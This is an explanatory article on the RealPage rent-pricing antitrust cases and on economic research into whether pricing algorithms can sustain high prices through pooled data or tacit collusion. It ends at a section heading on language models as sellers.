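# RealPage as a test case for algorithmic collusion law and AI governance

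## What did RealPage's software do, and how did the cases end?

RealPage is a company in Richardson, Texas, that sells revenue management software to landlords. The software forecasts demand and recommends a rent for each apartment. Starting in 2022, renters accused RealPage of letting competing landlords coordinate their rents through a shared algorithm, and the US Justice Department and several states later did the same. The lawsuits were among the first to test whether competitors can fix prices through software without discussing prices with one another.

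The main law at issue is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show that two or more independent parties committed to a common course of action. The agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken, since a court may infer it from how the parties behaved. But a landlord who acts alone does not violate Section 1, however high the rent.

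Courts judge agreements in two ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements, especially price fixing among competitors, are illegal without proof of harm, even if the prices were reasonable. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. That usually means a long dispute between economists, which plaintiffs often lose.

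High prices can also arise without any agreement. Suppose two landlords own buildings across the street from each other. Each reads the other's advertised rents and expects the other to match any cut within days, so neither cuts. Their tenants may pay as much as they would to a cartel. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other. It is lawful on its own. RealPage's customers each signed a contract with RealPage, not with one another, and much of the litigation has been about whether their conduct nonetheless went beyond tacit collusion.

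### How the software arrived at a rent

Most of the public record on how the software worked comes from RealPage's accusers. The fullest account of the renters' side is in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. In it, the judge summarised their complaint and took its factual allegations as true, as the rules require at that stage. The government's version is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with RealPage to the public. RealPage has not admitted the wrongdoing alleged in either document.

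RealPage has sold three rent-pricing products. It acquired YieldStar from Camden Property Trust, a large landlord, in 2002, and Lease Rent Options (LRO) from the Rainmaker Group in 2017. In 2020 it launched AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which combined the two older platforms with newer prediction models. The most important legal difference between the products is where they get their data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, AIRM and YieldStar draw on confidential data collected from many competing landlords. LRO uses the data a landlord enters, which could be public but has at times included rivals' confidential figures. The Department therefore directed its Section 1 claims at AIRM and YieldStar. The renters sued over all three products and alleged that by 2020 RealPage had combined them into a single database. The two accounts of LRO are hard to reconcile, and no trial has determined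 which is closer to the truth.

According to the government, a rent recommendation begins with the landlord's own records. Landlords keep leases and collect rent in property management software, such as RealPage's OneSite. AIRM and YieldStar took in rental applications, signed new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections from these programs. Much of this data is nonpublic and competitively sensitive. For example, a signed lease shows the rent a tenant agreed to pay, which may be lower than the publicly advertised rent.

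RealPage used these data at two points, model training and runtime operation. In training, it analyzed data to create or adjust the models that predict supply or demand. AIRM has three such models. AI Demand estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit at a particular property. AI Supply I and AI Supply II estimate how likely a tenant is to renew an expiring lease, the first before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and the second afterward. At runtime, the finished software recommends prices for a particular property. The models' predictions are only some of the inputs at this stage, and the Department alleged that competitors' confidential data were used here too.

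For each building, the software used data from competing properties on a peer list. RealPage and landlords also called or emailed competitors for figures, a practice known as market surveys. Until September 2024, the software used the survey results to work out where a floor plan stood in its market. If a building had less than two years of its own history, the software could use another property's records to fill the gap.

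The software then recommended a rent for each floor plan and a price for each unit. *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing its lawsuit, quotes a RealPage executive telling a landlord that competitor data can help it see when it "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day". This sales remark doesn't measure the data's effect on rents, but it suggests what RealPage thought the data were worth to a customer. The Department also alleged that AIRM and YieldStar contained "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rival landlords' rents above the competitive level.

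A recommended rent affects tenants only once a landlord adopts it. According to the renters' complaint, RealPage had reason to want all its clients to do so. If nine of ten landlords in a market adopt a recommended increase, the tenth can undercut them and fill its building while the others have vacancies. The renters alleged that RealPage therefore assigned pricing advisers to review clients' pricing daily, issue weekly reports and challenge departures from the recommended rent. Some landlords instead relied on their own revenue managers, whom RealPage trained. At quarterly meetings, RealPage told clients how much revenue they had supposedly lost by deviating, and from late 2019 it recorded which employee had asked for each exception.

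Landlords could also turn on auto-accept, a setting that adopts recommendations within chosen limits without review. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, had given its standard auto-accept settings to a competitor, Willow Bridge, whose director of revenue management had asked for them. The settings included the daily and weekly limits and the days Greystar used the feature.

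By the renters' figures, landlords were using YieldStar to price about 1.5 million apartments at the start of 2016. The purchase of LRO doubled that to three million, and by the end of 2022 RealPage's software was pricing over four million. The renters also alleged that clients accepted its recommendations upwards of 80 to 90 percent of the time. Elsewhere in the same complaint, they describe 80 to 85 percent as a target that RealPage's advisers worked towards, so the alleged figure may not be a measured rate. A high rate also wouldn't show why landlords accepted the recommendations. An adviser may have pressed them to, or the recommendations may have been close to what they would have charged anyway.

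RealPage's general defence is that landlords can refuse any recommendation and that the software improves efficiency by helping owners match rents to demand. Fortune (2025) also reported that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations. Both claims could be true without settling the legal question. A landlord who can reject any particular price might still have agreed to start from a pool of its rivals' confidential data. Efficiency is a defence only under the rule of reason, so it may help RealPage only if a court applies that test.

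### From the first lawsuits to the settlements

The dispute began in 2022, when ProPublica published an investigation of RealPage's part in setting rents. In it, legal experts warned that landlords using the software might end up acting like a cartel. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, handled the cases together from April 2023. That December, the judge let the apartment renters' claims go forward and dismissed a parallel suit over student housing.

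The Justice Department and eight states filed their own civil suit in North Carolina on August 23, 2024. They alleged under Section 1 of the Sherman Act that landlords had unlawfully agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to use its software in a way that aligned their pricing. They also brought a claim under Section 2, which forbids monopolization and does not require an agreement. The Department put RealPage's share of the market for commercial apartment-pricing software at about 80 percent. It argued that RealPage's store of landlords' data shut out honest rivals, who could not keep up without making similar data-sharing deals.

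The Department amended its complaint on January 7, 2025. Larsen (2025) reported that it added six landlords as defendants and two more states as plaintiffs, and disclosed a deal in which another landlord, Cortland, agreed to cooperate. The Department had dropped a separate criminal investigation of RealPage in December 2024. The District of Columbia, which was suing RealPage and local landlords separately, amended its own complaint on January 8, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

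RealPage settled with the Justice Department on November 24, 2025. The settlement is a consent decree, an agreement that a court enters as an enforceable judgment, and it restricts how RealPage may use landlords' nonpublic data. RealPage paid no damages and admitted nothing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

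The money in the renters' case came from landlords. A first group of settlements in October 2025 was worth $141.8 million, including $50 million from Greystar. A second group, which the renters brought to the court in May 2026, added more than $218 million. Law360's *IN RE*, a running list of events in the case, records $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million from Mid-America Apartment Communities. On October 15, 2026, the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totaling $359,925,000. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025, and renters can file claims until January 29, 2027. The fund comes to about $90 for each of the four million apartments in the renters' complaint, for seven years of rent, before any lawyers' fees.

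RealPage is not one of the 41 settling defendants listed on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, so there are no settlement terms between it and the renters to report. Two large landlords, Essex Property Trust and UDR, are also missing from the list, although the renters' lawyers name both as defendants. *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, by Robins Kaplan, one of the firms leading the renters' case, describes the litigation as ongoing against additional defendants. The headline of Strupp's article, which describes the case as wrapping up, is accurate only for the landlords that paid.

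### The cases that remain

Ten states had joined the Justice Department's suit by the time of the federal settlement, but none of them took part in the deal. Nine states have settled separately with individual landlords. Greystar agreed to pay them $7 million in November 2025, and LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay the same amount in June 2026. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims against it moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The states asked the judge to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. When the judge approved the federal settlement, the Charlotte station WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was still active.

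Other attorneys general are suing separately. New Jersey's federal case against RealPage and a dozen landlords was still in the early exchange of evidence when Law360 published *NJ Judge Orders RealPage Parties To Renew Discovery Talks*. The District of Columbia has collected $9.3 million in settlements with two landlords, in addition to earlier deals, and is still suing RealPage.

The renters' settlements have narrowed what some of these governments can win. On July 16, 2026, the judge in Tennessee ruled that the settlements bar the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington from claiming damages on their residents' behalf. They may still seek civil fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords. The ruling removes much of the money at stake, but liability is still an open question because a court must find a violation before it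 can impose a fine, unless the defendant settles.

As of early December 2026, no trial has decided whether RealPage broke the law. The District's case had come closest, with a jury trial set for March 29, 2027, but a judge has since vacated that date, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports. RealPage and the government agreed to settle "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The landlords who paid to settle with the renters deny all wrongdoing.

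## When does using the same pricing program amount to price fixing?

Competitors who use the same pricing program can be liable for price fixing if they have agreed with one another to follow it. RealPage's customers each had a separate contract with RealPage, and the hard question is whether they also had an agreement with one another. The main rulings on that question came before any trial, so they decide only whether the alleged facts make an agreement plausible.

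### Five fish markets and one fisherman

In its December 2023 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee gave the example of a fisherman who supplies trout to five fish markets. Each supply deal is a vertical agreement, meaning one between businesses at different levels of a supply chain. If the five markets also share an understanding that they will all use this fisherman and sell his trout at 5 percent above the market price, the arrangement is a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The fisherman is the hub, the markets are the spokes, and the understanding among the markets is the rim. Without that understanding, there are only five separate supply contracts, even if all five markets end up charging the same price.

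An email recording the markets' deal would be direct evidence of a rim, but conspirators seldom write such emails, so courts usually have to infer the agreement from conduct. The classic example is the Supreme Court's 1939 decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States*. A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge minimum ticket prices. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew that its competitors had received the same request. The Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even without a previous agreement. Three years later, in *United States v. Masonite*, it found a conspiracy among companies that had each negotiated alone with the hub and learned only over time that their contracts were part of a larger arrangement.

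Competitors often do the same thing for their own separate reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court therefore held that a complaint alleging parallel conduct must also include facts suggesting an agreement. Courts call these facts plus factors. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee considers whether the defendants acted uniformly, whether they exchanged relevant information or had the chance to, and whether they shared a motive to conspire. It gives most weight to whether each defendant's conduct would have been against its own interest if it had acted alone.

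Plaintiffs don't have to rule out innocent explanations in their complaint. Later, after they have had access to the defendants' documents, they need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

### Sharing data and agreeing on prices

A landlord that sends RealPage the rents from its signed leases has not necessarily agreed to charge any particular rent. Antitrust law treats information exchange separately from price fixing. Plaintiffs can challenge an exchange directly under the rule of reason, as an agreement that does more harm than good, or offer it as evidence of a further agreement on prices.

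In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard manufacturers that checked prices with one another, the Supreme Court said that exchanging price data is not illegal per se. The effect on competition depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices carry the greatest risk. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared data on employees' pay, a federal appeals court said that exchanging information can help support an inference of price fixing.

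The renters alleged that the data in RealPage's pool were current, nonpublic and specific to individual properties. The landlords replied that they never shared data with each other and that any competitor data they could see was aggregated and anonymous. But the renters alleged that each client learned from RealPage's peer lists whose data would affect its prices, and could ask RealPage to add particular competitors.

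### What persuaded the Tennessee court

To show that the landlords' rents had moved together, the renters bought rent data for nine metropolitan areas and presented graphs of what they called perfectly coordinated increases. The judge rejected the graphs because they showed at most that rents rose between 2013 and 2023, which could have happened in a competitive market. The judge also saw no difference in them between the years before and after January 2016, when the conspiracy allegedly began.

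The judge did accept that the landlords had changed their strategy in parallel. According to the renters, landlords used to put "heads in beds", cutting rents when necessary to keep buildings full, but after adopting RealPage's software they raised rents even if more apartments stood empty. At Camden, the landlord from which RealPage had bought YieldStar, turnover rates rose by around 15 percentage points in 2006 after the company began using the software. Its chief executive said that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million.

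The renters supported this account with statistical regressions that estimated how closely rents followed vacancies in four metropolitan areas. In Atlanta, vacancy rates explained 83 percent of the variation in rents from 2011 to 2016, but only 19.3 percent from 2016 to 2022. The results for Orlando, Dallas and Phoenix were similar.

These figures suggest that something other than vacancies came to drive rents, though they are weaker evidence of what that was. Pooled data may have been responsible, but the later period also included the pandemic and a burst of inflation. The landlords did not argue against the regressions at this stage, but they pointed out that several of the executives' statements dated from well before 2016. The judge answered that landlords could have changed strategy at different times, with the effects becoming measurable by 2016.

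The renters also cited a remark by an executive at ECI Group, a landlord, that "we are all technically competitors" but that RealPage's LRO program "helps us to work together". The judge found the remark significant but did not treat it as direct evidence, because getting from it to price fixing still took several inferences.

The judge found the data sharing itself most persuasive. Each landlord gave RealPage confidential data, knowing that RealPage would require the same of competing landlords and use all of it to recommend rents. The judge reasoned that sharing was in a landlord's interest "if and only if" the landlord knew it would benefit from its competitors' data in return.

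### Could a landlord share its data without an understanding?

The "only if" is too strong as a general claim. Suppose the software is worth $3,000 a year to a landlord when it uses only the landlord's own records, and letting competitors benefit from those records costs the landlord $1,000. The landlord gains by signing up even if no competitor contributes data. The judge's reasoning works only when the software, without competitors' data, is worth less than the secrecy the landlord gives up.

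There is some evidence that the software was useful without the pool. The renters themselves alleged that one RealPage client, AvalonBay, had kept competitors' confidential data out of its recommendations. But if landlords could use the software without joining the pool, those that joined may have wanted what the pool offered.

Even a landlord that joined only for its competitors' data may not have had an understanding with them. It could have seen that many nearby buildings were already contributing data and decided to join. In that case it relied on RealPage's contracts with other landlords, without promising those landlords anything. The renters' best reply is to cite *Interstate Circuit*, because each landlord allegedly knew the plan, knew that its competitors had received the same offer, and accepted. A landlord would also be reluctant to reveal its real rents if it expected competitors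 to use them to undercut it.

The argument therefore makes an agreement to pool data plausible, but it is weaker evidence of an agreement on rents. The judge likewise concluded only that the renters had alleged "some level of horizontal conspiracy", an agreement among competitors to contribute data that RealPage would use in pricing one another's apartments.

### Why the choice of rule mattered

In a statement filed in November 2023, the Justice Department had urged the court to go further. It argued that competitors commit per se price fixing when they knowingly combine nonpublic data in an algorithm that they rely on to set prices, expecting their rivals to do the same. On this view, the landlords' freedom to reject a recommendation was no defence, because competitors can fix prices by agreeing on a starting point.

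The judge chose the rule of reason. The renters had not alleged when each landlord joined the conspiracy, and some landlords had become RealPage clients years before it supposedly began. Nor had the renters alleged that the landlords communicated directly to reach an agreement. By the renters' own figures, landlords departed from the recommendations as much as 10 to 20 percent of the time, and neither RealPage nor the other landlords could expel or otherwise punish a landlord that did. The judge also noted that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to new ways of doing business. The ruling addressed only the complaint and left open which rule should apply once the evidence was in.

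Under the rule of reason, the apartment renters had to describe plausible markets and show that the agreement was likely to harm competition in them. They named 45 metropolitan areas and estimated that RealPage priced between 25 and 53 percent of the apartments in 33 of them. The estimates were rough because they assumed RealPage had the same share of the software market in every city, but the judge accepted them for the time being. The landlords argued that the software raised revenue, spread out vacancies and cut administrative work. The judge replied that these effects benefited landlords, not the market.

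The student-housing complaint failed at this step. The judge found that the students, too, had plausibly alleged an agreement, on much the same evidence of data sharing. But they proposed a nationwide market, although students need to live near their own campus. They also proposed local markets as an alternative, but these sometimes combined distant campuses, including two in San Antonio fifteen miles apart, and the students had no figures for market power in any of them. Their main evidence of harm was a regression that found rents 10.9 percent higher at the defendants' properties, but it covered only four cities in a single month of an alleged 13-year conspiracy. Under the per se rule, the students would not have needed to prove a relevant market, market power or harm to competition.

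In December 2024 a federal court in Seattle took the Justice Department's side. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, renters made similar allegations about another company's rent-pricing software. They claimed that landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to trade confidential data for the ability to charge higher rents. The judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the per se rule applied to the alleged conspiracy, treating it as an ordinary agreement among competitors to fix prices, carried out with a new tool. The Tennessee judge had instead seen a new business practice that courts did not yet understand well.

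### Two appeals over the same hotel software

Two federal appeals courts have since considered pricing software for casino hotels. Both cases involve Cendyn, which in 2019 bought Rainmaker, the company that had sold LRO to RealPage. In both, hotel guests alleged that hotels gave the software nonpublic data on prices and occupancy, and that Cendyn's clients accepted the software's recommendations 90 percent of the time.

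The guests in Las Vegas lost on both their claims. The first was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The second was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The trial judge dismissed both, and the guests dropped the first on appeal. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), therefore assumed that the hotels had no agreement among themselves and considered only the licences.

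On that assumption, Bea found nothing in the licences that restrained competition for hotel rooms. They required Cendyn to provide software and the hotels to pay for it, but left each hotel free to set its own prices and use other software. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging for late check-out, but each still has the same reason to compete for guests. The fisherman in the Tennessee example supplies the fish, but pricing advice isn't an ingredient of a hotel room, so Bea also doubted that Cendyn was in a vertical relationship with the hotels at all.

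Two of Bea's footnotes limit the ruling. In one, he wrote that the analysis "might change" if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information among its clients, but they had made no such allegation. In the other, he wrote that the hotels' freedom to reject a recommendation would not protect them if they had agreed with one another to follow it. In September 2025, the guests asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Monterose's *9th Circ. Asked To Rethink Las Vegas Hotel Pricing Ruling* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to review it on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

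The guests in Atlantic City did better. They kept their hub-and-spoke claim and alleged that the software combined the hotels' nonpublic data to recommend prices to each of them. A trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the case for lack of a rim, but the Third Circuit revived it on July 29 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The court held that the trial judge had asked for too much detail about how the software handled the data, since the guests could not learn that before seeing Cendyn's documents.

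The guests also alleged that Cendyn discouraged hotels from overriding its prices and scored them on how often they did so. A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. The Third Circuit found this suspicious because casino hotels also earn money when guests gamble, so they should want to cut their rates when occupancy falls. The judges could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

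But there are other explanations. Hotels may have decided that rooms were worth more as a business in their own right. The court cited state reports showing that casino revenue fell from about 72 percent of the industry's total in 2017 to 55 percent in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. The higher room rates may have caused some of that shift, though, so the figures don't show which explanation is right. One defendant, the Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern. It opened in 2018, its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

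Lawyers disagree about how far the two appeals courts conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the Third Circuit broke from the Ninth. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit never had a hub-and-spoke claim before it.

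Morgan Lewis's reading is more persuasive, because the two courts decided different claims on different allegations. Both complaints included the 90 percent acceptance rate, so it cannot explain the different results. Only one alleged the pooling of data, a situation Bea had expressly left open. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among users can survive if plaintiffs allege that the software pools competitors' nonpublic data, and that courts will otherwise dismiss them. The Tennessee judge had made the same distinction in 2023, when the landlords cited an early ruling in the Las Vegas case.

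Much therefore depends on how lawyers draft complaints. The two groups of guests described the same family of products, and neither appeals court decided whether those products actually pool data. The Atlantic City guests will now have to prove that the products do.

### Spreadsheets and a guy named Bob

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argued in the hotel litigation that antitrust law should not punish companies for rational and efficient behaviour. In the Atlantic City appeal, it asked whether gas stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formula. If they would, many other businesses would be at legal risk, since competitors routinely buy the same software and read the same market reports.

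The Third Circuit accepted the warning but not the comparison to gas stations, because each station fills in its own spreadsheet and no information passes between them. The guests, by contrast, alleged that Cendyn's software used confidential data from every hotel to recommend prices, which each hotel could adopt while confident that the others would not undercut it.

Both the Tennessee court and the Third Circuit also relied on a test that Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, proposed in 2017. The test replaces the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" wherever it appears. If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing information from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

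The test is useful because it stops companies from using software as an excuse, but it doesn't prove that Bob's clients have agreed with one another. Five landlords could each hire Bob because he gives good advice, and plaintiffs would still need facts showing that the landlords were relying on a common plan. The answer also depends on what Bob knows. If he uses only public prices and each client's own records, he looks much more like the market researcher in Bea's example, and his clients would be price fixers only if they had agreed among themselves to do as he said.

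## Can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

In computer simulations, pricing algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement between the companies that use them. A large study of German petrol stations suggests that this has also happened in a real market. If so, customers can pay close to cartel prices without anyone violating Section 1, because tacit collusion is lawful.

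The competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke set out four scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017). In the messenger scenario, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry it out, which makes it an ordinary cartel. In the hub-and-spoke scenario, competitors use the same algorithm or supplier to set their prices. In the predictable agent scenario, each company separately adopts software that reacts predictably to rivals, so every seller can see that rivals would immediately match a price cut. In the self-learning machine, or "digital eye", scenario, a company programs its software only to maximise profit, and the software learns from experience to avoid price competition because it reduces profit.

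The allegations against RealPage fit the hub-and-spoke scenario. The predictable agent and self-learning machine scenarios are harder for the law to deal with because there may be no agreement for a court to find. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review of the early research, Dorner (2021) thought that it was too soon to change antitrust law for self-learning software, but that arrangements organised through a central pricing algorithm might already call for legislation.

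### Two sellers learning by trial and error

The best-known evidence for the self-learning scenario comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market with two sellers, each using its own Q-learning program. Q-learning is a simple method in which a program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that have worked well.

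In each period, both programs choose one of 15 prices. Each program knows the prices that both sellers charged in the previous period, and afterwards it learns its own profit. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After every period the program updates the one cell it has just used. In the paper's main experiment the rule is:

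new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best value in the next row)

Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the best value in the row it reaches next is 6.20, which is discounted to 5.89. The new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 5.89), or about 6.03. This higher value makes the program a little more likely to choose the same price again in that situation. The programs pick prices at random at first, then less and less often. They start with no information about demand, have no instruction to collude and cannot communicate.

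Each customer buys one of the two products or nothing. A product with price p gets a score of e^(4 × (2 − p)), and buying nothing gets a score of 1. Each seller's share of the customers is its product's score divided by the sum of the three scores. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If both sellers charge 1.47, each serves about 47 percent of the customers and makes a profit of about 0.223. This is the competitive outcome, because neither seller could earn more that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 and make a profit of about 0.338 on each.

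Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two points:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With an average profit of 0.315, the sellers captured (0.315 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 80 percent, of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. The economists tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and random exploration, and the average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the main experiment it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

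High profits alone don't show why neither program cut its price. To find out, once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both go back to pricing as they had learned to. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next five to seven periods.

One common outcome was for both sellers to charge 1.78. Each then earns about 0.323 per period under the demand formula. A seller that drops to 1.62 wins customers from its rival and earns about 0.355. But in the next period the rival's program cuts its price to about 1.54, and the first seller's profit falls to roughly 0.25. Across the experiment, more than 95 percent of the forced cuts that offered the largest immediate gain were unprofitable once the rival's response was counted. After small forced cuts, both programs charged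 even less than the forced price before recovering. This suggests that they had learned to punish price cuts, since programs merely drifting back to their usual prices wouldn't first go below the forced price.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Critics of this research doubt that the results would carry over to other algorithms. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, compared two ways of updating a program's estimates. Programs that learn only from the prices they charged can end up near the monopoly price, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned end up competing. This difference appears even when the programs give no weight to future profits. Retaliation can't deter programs that ignore future profits, so their high prices probably reflect poor learning.

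Newer work also finds that prices depend on the algorithm's design. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that learns only from its own profits. When two copies of it competed, their prices stayed close to the highest allowed. This market is a stricter test of collusion than the one in the Bologna experiment. Apartments are closer to the Bologna market, where the products differ and a seller that is undercut keeps some of its customers.

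The critics also object that learning takes too long. In one typical setting, the Bologna programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is more than 2,300 years for a landlord that changes its rents once a day. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel doubted that companies would adopt such slow programs, which competitors could exploit.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the charge of poor learning and answer it well, at least for their own market. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program had learned the best response to the other, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2 percent of the profit they could have earned. The programs also learned to compete when collusion made no sense. When the economists made them much more short-sighted, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to 16 percent, and programs with no memory of past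 prices made only modest gains. If poor learning were the main cause of the high prices, these changes shouldn't have mattered so much.

The economists' reply to the objection that the programs learn too slowly is weaker. They point out that profits began to rise well before the programs had settled, and that a company could train its software before using it. But when they matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, because the programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which is still far too long for a landlord.

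RealPage's alleged mechanism would avoid that difficulty. In the simulations, each seller has its own program, which sees only the sellers' posted prices and its own profits. RealPage's customers allegedly pooled confidential data in one system, so separate programs did not have to find a common price by trial and error. RealPage's products are also an older type of software. Calvano and Calzolari's *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* points out that the programmer of a traditional revenue management system controls its strategy, whereas a learning program develops its own.

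The simulations may help landlords in court. If separate algorithms can arrive at high prices independently, then high prices are weaker evidence of an agreement, and plaintiffs need to rely more on plus factors such as the exchange of data. Revenue management software can also raise prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) on systems that estimate demand without accounting for competitors. When two such systems raise prices together, each seller loses few customers, so its system underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. Keeping rivals' data out of the software therefore wouldn't guarantee competitive rents.

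### Petrol stations and apartments

Researchers seldom know which sellers in real markets use pricing software. Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in their pricing, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Stations might adopt software because their profits were already changing, so the economists used adoption across the rest of a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

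In the 2020 version of the study, adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent on average, but only at stations that had local competitors. Software that only cut costs or predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one station adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. Margins took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn.

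This study is the best field evidence for tacit collusion by algorithm, though it isn't conclusive. The economists inferred adoption from prices, so they couldn't tell which supplier a station used. Two neighbouring stations may have shared a supplier, which could have raised their margins by acting as a hub. For RealPage, the study is a reason to look at how many competitors in an area use the software, since its effect on a single adopter may be small.

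In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) collected data on which US property managers had adopted pricing software and combined it with apartment rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. They first found that the software helped landlords respond to demand. Buildings that used it raised rents more than other buildings in the same market during booms and cut them more during busts.

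Better responses to demand can raise rents without coordination, so the economists built a model of how tenants choose between buildings. They used it to calculate the markups landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and if those using the software also took account of one another's profits. The second set of markups fitted the data better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment. Over the seven years covered by the renters' settlements, that would come to about $2,100, compared with roughly $90 per apartment in the settlement fund.

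RealPage denies that its software coordinates rents. The finding about booms and busts supports its claim that the software helps landlords match rents to demand, but the comparison of markups suggests that something else was also going on. If the landlords that adopted the software had higher costs or more desirable buildings in ways the data didn't capture, those differences could look like coordination in the model's results. The study also can't separate the effect of pooled data from that of RealPage's pricing advisers or the rules built into its software. Its findings about rents don't show that the landlords had an agreement.

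Experiments can test whether landlords' freedom to refuse a recommendation protects tenants. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) put 129 people into groups of three competing producers. In each of 25 rounds, the players chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Each player would earn about 613 per round at the competitive output, and about 817 if all three cut production by a third.

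Some players received private recommendations from an algorithm that the researchers had secretly biased towards the lower output. They were free to ignore the advice, but they kept production low and earned profits above the competitive level. So advice can weaken competition even when people make every final decision. The researchers did not test the case closest to the allegations against RealPage, in which all the competitors receive the same biased advice. They cite work by Hunold and Werner (2025) in which shared recommendations helped sellers keep prices high.

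### Language models as sellers

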